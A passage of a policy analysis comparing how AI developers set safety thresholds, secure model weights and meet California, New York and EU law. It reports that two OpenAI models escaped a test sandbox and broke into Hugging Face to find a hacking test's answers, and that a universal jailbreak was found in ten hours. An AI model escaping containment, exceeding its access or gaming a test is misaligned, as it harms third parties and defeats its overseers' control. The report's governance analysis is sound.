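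OpenAI's argument was similar but less precise. It accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered the risk "sufficiently minimized" because such jailbreaks were hard to find, it could ban people who looked for dangerous content, and it expected to learn of public jailbreaks and fix them. It relied on monitoring and bans to stop an attacker who found a jailbreak and told nobody, but a banned user can open another account. OpenAI had measures against this but didn't report how well they worked. It tested its enforcement process on two days of red-teamers' traffic, and its staff banned the accounts. Since OpenAI had sent those accounts for review itself, the test showed that staff could recognise an attacker, but not that the system could find one among millions of ordinary users.

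OpenAI also used the quizzes to dismiss the worry that someone might gather harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions. An hour-long quiz is poor evidence about that risk, especially since OpenAI expected a real attack to take weeks or months.

Google DeepMind kept its safety case private. The model card lists the types of safeguard and states that the case addressed the risks the company had identified, but it does not include the argument, so outsiders cannot check it.

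OpenAI and Google made the final judgment on their safeguards internally. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group read a confidential safeguards report and found the protections sufficient. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the company's safety case. Anthropic published its full argument with sensitive details removed, and made its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for investigating within 30 days if an important part of the argument stopped being true. Outsiders tested the safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI by attacking them, which is different from deciding whether the results were good enough for release.

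OpenAI still won praise from biosecurity specialists. Teran commended the company for acting without definitive evidence of danger, and for its detailed system card and extensive outside testing, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The praise for openness is fair, because OpenAI reported its failures as well as its successes, and in far more detail than Google did two weeks later. The claim that OpenAI's example was "industry leading" is more doubtful, since Anthropic had published a fuller argument in May.

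Teran also asked how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet trusted researchers, and how quickly it would catch a malicious user. The published tests partly answer the first question but do not answer the other two.

### Protection against theft

All of this protection disappears if someone steals the model's weights. RAND published a widely used scale for this danger in 2024. Each level describes the kind of attacker a company should be able to stop:

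| RAND security level | Attackers the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those agencies in their highest-priority operations |

Google DeepMind's framework called for security level 2 at the CBRN threshold. The company said it already met that level, so Deep Think needed no new security work whether or not it reached the threshold. Google gave no evidence that outsiders could use to check whether it met level 2.

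ASL-3 seems closest to RAND's level 3, though Anthropic did not equate the two. ASL-3 covers attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and some insiders. It excludes attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten exceptionally capable non-state groups, and employees who can get access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic had widened the exclusion for insiders eight days before the release.

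Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data the most unusual of its new controls. Model weights are very large files, so slowing their transfer gives the company time to notice a theft. A thief copying one terabyte would need about 28 hours at ten megabytes a second, and nearly 12 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic did not publish the limits and called the system preliminary. It expected to lower them over time, until a thief who had already broken in would find it very hard to remove the weights unnoticed.

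Anthropic now required employees who needed access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access was time-limited. It also let only approved software run on staff computers and tightened its review of changes to sensitive code. Security work occupied 5.2% of its employees, compared with the 5 to 10% it had expected to need. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements.

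Anthropic had done some of this work before it designated Opus 4. It published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, when many of the measures were already in place. But it needed the full set running before it could release the model under ASL-3, and Google had no equivalent deadline.

OpenAI's requirements are harder to place on RAND's scale. The High standard in its framework requires several overlapping defences, strict limits on access, multi-person approval of critical changes, round-the-clock monitoring and regular independent audits. These are sound practices, but the standard doesn't specify a RAND level or which attackers the company should be able to stop. A company could follow all of them and still be unable to keep out a determined criminal group.

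The evidence on security for ChatGPT agent was thin. The system card has one general section on security, which mentions access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and specialist teams. It doesn't say which of these were new, or whether together they met the High standard. OpenAI wrote that it had adopted safeguards "consistent with High capability models", which may or may not include security. In its framework, OpenAI promises public summaries of security findings and audits, and such a summary could have settled the question.

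Google's lower security requirement can reasonably be defended. Its threshold describes a poorly funded amateur, who will not break into Google. The danger is that a more capable group steals the model and passes it on. Anthropic considered that unlikely, because the thieves would have to make the model widely available before the company could get it shut down. If Anthropic is right, extra security adds less to public safety than the filters do. Still, a theft would be much harder to reverse than a jailbreak, which a company can repair within days.

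### The requirements in 2026

Anthropic has since changed what it asks of itself and others. In its policy as of July 2026, it promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could help create novel weapons, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

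The same policy separates these plans from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against "opportunistic theft" of their weights. That is close to RAND's level 2, the one Google chose in 2025, so Anthropic now holds itself to a higher standard than it considers necessary for everyone. For novel weapons, it holds itself to a lower standard than it recommends. It thinks the industry would probably need something like level 4, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

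The 2026 policy also relies less on fixed safety levels and more on written arguments that the risk is acceptable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a company can always convince itself if it wants to release a model badly enough: "They promise make a good argument. They decide what is a good argument." The criticism also applies to the 2025 decisions, in which each company judged its own safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Such reviews should make a weak argument harder to defend, if the reviewers see enough of the evidence that Anthropic withholds from the public.

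## Can a developer avoid duties by writing its own threshold?

A developer can largely avoid duties by writing its own threshold. California's safety law enforces whatever threshold a developer has written, and New York's will do the same. European law is a stronger check because a regulator can dispute the developer's judgment. A developer could avoid a duty by raising the threshold, postponing the decision on whether a model has reached it, changing the policy before a launch, or pointing to a rival's weaker safeguards. There are documented cases of the first three, though most are small or ambiguous. No developer is known to have cited a rival's release as a reason to ease safeguards on any of the 2025 models.

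### Setting the threshold higher

xAI's limit on answers and Meta's old comparison with rival models both let a capable model avoid stronger duties. OpenAI also raised its biology threshold somewhat in April 2025. Under its 2023 framework, a model was High if it enabled people with basic training to create a CBRN threat, or if it enabled an expert to develop a novel one. The revised framework kept a version of the first condition but moved novel threats up to Critical, the next level, and counted only "highly dangerous" ones. A model that helped experts invent a moderately dangerous new agent would therefore have been High before the change and might not be afterwards. Nothing published suggests that o3 was such a model, so the change probably didn't affect its determination.

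A developer can also drop a whole category of danger. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that, in the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It still prohibited political manipulation and investigated influence operations, but the framework no longer had a persuasion threshold that could delay a release.

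OpenAI returned to harmful manipulation in May 2026 because European rules list it among the risks a developer must assess. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document OpenAI published to meet its legal duties, covers manipulation but sets no capability levels for it and calls the company's approach "exploratory".

A model may still reach a threshold that looks very high. The April 2025 piece *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity "extremely high". Less than 17 months later, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached it, Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*.

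### Postponing the determination

If a duty begins only when someone determines that a model has reached a threshold, it does not apply until that determination is made. Google DeepMind's three-month delay over Deep Think is the clearest example from 2025, though the delay saved the company little work.

A delay could have mattered much more at OpenAI in July 2026. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a hacking test. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical finding would have required the company to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

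Several safety specialists thought the models had met the Critical definition, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this and said a review was under way. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading favoured Critical but saw room for dispute. The definition mentions previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the models might not have exploited the most serious kind.

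That objection applies to only half of the definition. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Outsiders could not easily judge whether the break-in met that condition, because the answer depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the strategy was.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests, and had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It does not name the unreleased model from the July incident or explain how OpenAI classified that model. OpenAI could evidently make a difficult determination quickly, but its framework set no deadline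 for one.

### Changing the policy shortly before a launch

OpenAI's revised framework is dated 15 April 2025, and o3 came out the next day. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May and released Claude Opus 4 under that standard eight days later.

Anthropic's change, which it called "a minor revision", concerned employees who might steal a model. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, skilled employees working for a government. The new version also excluded sophisticated insiders with no connection to a state.

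Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that a company should not quietly lower its requirements at the last minute to meet them. He also thought the change was larger than Anthropic suggested. The exclusion covers people who can access the systems that process model weights, which could include a large share of an AI company's technical staff.

A reasonable argument for the narrower standard is that ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop criminal groups and similar attackers, and a skilled employee with legitimate access is much harder to stop than an outsider. Anthropic still added controls that make insider theft harder. But it had published its ASL-3 security plans in October 2024 and could have narrowed the standard then, when critics had time to respond. Under the older wording, Anthropic might have had to delay Opus 4 or admit that it had not met the standard.

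Anthropic generally defends such revisions by calling the policy "a living document" that should change as the company learns. It had used this reasoning before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also disclosed that its tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin it had promised, and it changed the policy to acknowledge this. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosures, and the old rules may have been impractical, but in both cases it dealt with a shortfall partly by changing the rule.

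Anthropic made a later change shortly before a much harder decision. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. The following month it decided, with uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold. In its summary of the change, Anthropic did not say whether the new threshold was easier or harder to reach, so the timing alone doesn't show that the change helped the model stay below it.

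OpenAI began rewriting its whole framework in August 2026, when Astra might already have crossed the Critical threshold. In April 2025, it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. The old framework required a halt only until OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, so the company could end the halt by writing a standard for them. However, another passage required it to minimise the risk during development as well.

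OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, paused about two weeks of training on models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring for OpenAI's most capable training runs added roughly 20% to their computing needs. These precautions were expensive, so the rewrite was not simply an attempt to escape the old rule. But OpenAI chose which activities to stop, while its framework had called for a halt to further development.

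### Easing safeguards because of a rival

In the frameworks in force in mid-2025, all three companies kept some freedom to do less if their competitors did less.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival must do | Release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Fail to adopt similar protocols |
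| What the company may then do | Adjust the safeguards it requires | Lower the safeguards it requires | Decide not to adopt its own protocols |
| What it promises in return | Announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate | Nothing specific |

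OpenAI's clause is the strictest. The company must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and share information to show that its own safeguards are still better. But those safeguards may not need to be very good if the rival is careless. If the rival's filters stop 30% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could let its figure fall to 40% and remain more protective. The main obstacle would then be its promise not to meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether a change would do that.

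Under a less conspicuous passage in OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. That passage doesn't require an announcement. A rival's weak protections could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI formally using the clause or meeting its conditions.

Anthropic's clause doesn't require the company to stay ahead of the rival, but the public admission would be embarrassing. Outsiders have the least to hold Google DeepMind to, because it presents its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and reserves the right to make its own adoption depend on what others do.

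In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without any safety results, which gave the other companies a good opportunity to use these clauses. OpenAI nevertheless put its High safeguards on ChatGPT agent a week later, and Google DeepMind added protections to Deep Think two weeks after that.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Previously, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards because of a rival only as an exception, which it would have had to announce. The rewrite made this flexibility part of the policy's normal structure. Anthropic can now fall short of the industry-wide recommendations without breaking a promise, because it never committed to meeting them alone. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

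The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic now publishes detailed safety goals and reports on the risk from all its deployed models. In April 2026 it clarified that it can still pause development when the policy doesn't require it, but this doesn't commit it to doing so. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause at certain danger points.

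### Whose threshold does the law enforce?

California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but the law does not set the level of those thresholds.

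SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition identifies which disasters developers should consider, but doesn't specify how much help to a novice is too much.

A company can also change its framework without the state's permission. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so it could loosen a rule, release a model the next day, and explain the change weeks later.

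Even so, SB 53 requires more of a company than following its own framework. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment when they release a frontier model, and must regularly report to the state on risks from using their models internally. They may not mislead the public about these risks or about whether they follow their framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law firm Steptoe lists failing to publish a framework and failing to submit a required incident report as examples of violations.

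New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a common standard by prohibiting the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. But it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

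The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

The Code does not set a common capability threshold either, but it requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they normally define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must justify these levels, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories also commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going "beyond best practice" (METR,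 2025). A developer with unusually lax thresholds would find it hard to claim that its framework meets this definition.

#### Two equal models under three laws

Suppose two companies, Strict and Lenient, finish identical models on the same day, and both are large enough for all three sets of rules to apply. Much like o3 and Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the models might be able to help novices with biological weapons, but this hasn't been proven. Strict's framework requires filters and better security whenever Strict can't rule out that danger. Lenient's framework requires them only after a trial has shown that novices succeed.

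| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Must apply the safeguards it promised | Same | Must apply them, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Lenient | May release without them, if it follows its framework and is honest about the risk | Same | Must justify its threshold and show that the risk is acceptable without them |
| Can a regulator require Lenient to do more? | Not under this law | Not under this law | Yes |
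| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, only Strict can break the law by releasing its model without the safeguards. It could release the model legally by first adopting Lenient's framework and publishing its reasons. Lenient would face legal trouble if it told the public that its model could not help a novice when its own tests suggested otherwise, but it could avoid this by saying less.

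The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can question both companies, demand documents, and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Commission has also been able to impose fines since August 2026. The two models could therefore end up with the same protections, but this would depend on the AI Office's judgment because no written threshold guarantees it.

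These powers came too late for most of the 2025 determinations. The EU duties began on 2 August that year, the day after Google DeepMind released Deep Think and five days before the release of GPT-5. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

#### "Similarly safe" models

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm, or know of any other difference likely to increase the risk. A qualifying model may not need independent external evaluators. OpenAI's legal framework also cites the provision as a reason not to update a model's risk report.

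The Code makes it difficult for a developer to excuse its own lax decision by citing another company's. The developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which it has for its own models but will rarely have for a competitor's. Lenient could not simply point to Strict's model and claim the same treatment.

The provision is more useful for arguments within a company, such as Anthropic's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 3.7. It also limits how far a developer can shift its threshold, because a model normally has to have gone through a full assessment before it can serve as a reference. A developer therefore can't clear a long chain of slightly stronger models by comparing each one with the last. But if a developer wrongly judged the reference model's risk acceptable, it could repeat the mistake by clearing a later model of equal ability.

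### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a company had broken SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the company's limits on all three of its main hacking tests.

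The Midas Project argued that this designation triggered a duty OpenAI had not met. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards for models that are High in cybersecurity, including protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model itself pursues harmful aims, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The list contains no further condition.

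OpenAI replied that the duty applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. In the next column of the same table, which describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that certain dangers arise "in conjunction with" that ability. In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

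The critics have the better reading of the text. Elsewhere, the framework already proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with High capability in any area, so the cybersecurity rule would add little if it also required both. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's reading does fit the rule's purpose, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to get around its developer's controls.

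The interpretation of the disputed requirement mattered because OpenAI probably had not met it. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards against these internal risks.

Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the evidence was mixed. The model failed some of OpenAI's hardest simulated attacks and solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage operations. But OpenAI wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures and its experts' judgment.

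OpenAI therefore applied two standards of proof to the same model. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had not found enough evidence of that ability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it might well have been required to apply the extra safeguards under its own interpretation.

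OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the complaint has no known outcome. Johnston said a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law required so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

In May 2026 OpenAI named its new Frontier Governance Framework as the document that fulfils its duties under SB 53. The new framework copies much of the wording of the older High and Critical thresholds but omits the disputed clause and the promise to halt development at Critical. Both remained in the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said was still "the foundation" of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

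Developers have good reasons to separate legal duties from broader ambitions, particularly when laws use different definitions, but doing so may make the broader promises harder to enforce. If California treats only the new document as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, breaking the disputed rule would not by itself violate the duty to follow that framework, although a misleading public statement about the rule might still get OpenAI into legal trouble.

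The original concern became more pressing after models broke into Hugging Face in July. One of them had been running without the relevant monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston argued that OpenAI could no longer say its models lacked long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

### What a strict threshold costs

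Critics usually argue that self-written thresholds put careful companies at a disadvantage. A developer with a strict threshold has to pay for filters and security and accept delays, while a competitor with a lenient one can release sooner and annoy fewer users. SB 53 may strengthen the incentive to write lenient thresholds, because a company can violate only the commitments it has made. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of ignoring a misalignment safeguard partly because OpenAI had written one down.

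SB 53's penalties are too small to change that calculation much. If a company spends $100 million on computing for a training run, monitoring that adds 20% costs another $20 million, while the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. A large European fine would be a much stronger deterrent, since a fine of 3% of annual revenue is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

The companies' conduct is the best reply to the incentive argument. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to models without proof that the models were dangerous. OpenAI did so again with GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity and with Astra at the Critical level, where precautions were much more burdensome. A company interested only in avoiding duties could have called the evidence inconclusive and added no protections.

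These decisions don't prove that the companies acted against their interests, because announcing that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises its abilities. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider made this point about Astra, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. OpenAI could tell the world that its models were extremely good at hacking and then take credit for slowing down. A company can therefore improve its reputation more reliably with a dramatic designation than with the routine safeguards that should follow it.

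Reputational pressure also works best on companies that already have a reputation to protect. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in the same article thought that only the leading developers were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI ever would voluntarily. xAI's record in 2025 is roughly consistent with that doubt, though it did add biology filters that no law required.

Ordinary liability also puts pressure on developers, wherever they set their thresholds. SB 53's incident-reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because they exclude the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running and apply only to incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. State officials pursued the company anyway. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) joined a group of states in writing to OpenAI, criticising it for not confirming that its test environment was isolated.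 California served a subpoena in September, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the state accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also called OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A court could find that OpenAI had been careless even if it had followed its own framework. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and this one concerned a break-in that had already affected another company. Litigation gives less protection against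 a biological attack, where the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing. It had opposed an earlier California safety bill and did not support SB 53 until the governor signed it. A company already paying for monitoring has some commercial reason to want its competitors to pay too, and in this case that interest coincides with public safety.

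Outside evaluators with enough access can make a developer's convenient determination harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex and its safeguards, and developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI published that result and released the model anyway, relying on its other protections.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Their staff publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators with this access may notice a postponed determination or a last-minute policy change before the public does. But they still depend on the company for access, and the company decides whether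 its model has reached the threshold.
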